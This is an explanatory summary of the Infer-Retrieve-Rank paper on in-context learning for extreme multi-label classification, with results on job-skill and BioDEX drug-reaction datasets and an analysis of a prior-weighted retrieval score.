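*In-Context Learning for Extreme Multi-Label Classification* (D'Oosterlinck et al., 2024) describes Infer-Retrieve-Rank, a system for sets of 10,000 or more labels. Llama 2 7B first guesses labels for the text without seeing the list. An embedding model then finds the real labels closest to these guesses, and GPT-4 ranks them. The system needs only about 50 labelled examples, which a program uses to choose demonstrations for the prompts.

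They tested it on three sets of job advertisements, HOUSE, TECH and TECHWOLF, where the system must pick the required skills from a list of about 13,900. A fourth dataset, BioDEX, contains medical papers on the harmful effects of drugs, with about 24,300 possible reactions to choose from. The score, shown in the table as a percentage, is the share of a text's correct labels that appear in the system's top five, adjusted for texts with more than five correct labels.

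| Method | HOUSE | TECH | TECHWOLF | BioDEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always listing the most common labels | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 20.4 |
| Matching the text directly to labels | 26.2 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama 2's guesses, matched to labels | 42.5 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 20.7 |
| The same, then ranked by GPT-4 | 56.5 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 24.7 |
| Best fine-tuned system | 56.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 42.9 |

On job skills, the system performed about as well as systems that other researchers had trained on more than 100,000 examples. Much of the improvement came before GPT-4 received any labels. Llama 2's guesses are short phrases, which are easier to match with a skill's name than a whole sentence from an advertisement. GPT-4's ranking then added 5 to 14 points. There is no score for a language model given the full list of labels, so the gain over a standalone classifier is unknown.

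The system did much worse on drug reactions. It scored only 4 points higher than a fixed list of the most common reactions and 18 points lower than a small fine-tuned model. Half of the papers are longer than about 20,000 characters, and the system has to separate a drug's harmful effects from the other medical conditions mentioned in the papers.

For BioDEX, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also adjusted the retriever to favour common labels. If $s_i$ is the similarity of label $i$ to the guesses and $p_i$ is the label's share of the training data, the adjusted score is

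$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i \cdot \log_{10}(1000\,p_i + 10)$$

The adjustment multiplies similarity by 1.78 for a reaction with a 5% share and by 1.00 for one with a 0.01% share, so the rarer reaction needs almost 1.8 times the similarity to the guesses to rank equally. This can raise the average score, since most papers report common reactions, but it makes the retriever more likely to leave a tail label off the shortlist, and GPT-4 can't choose a label that isn't there.
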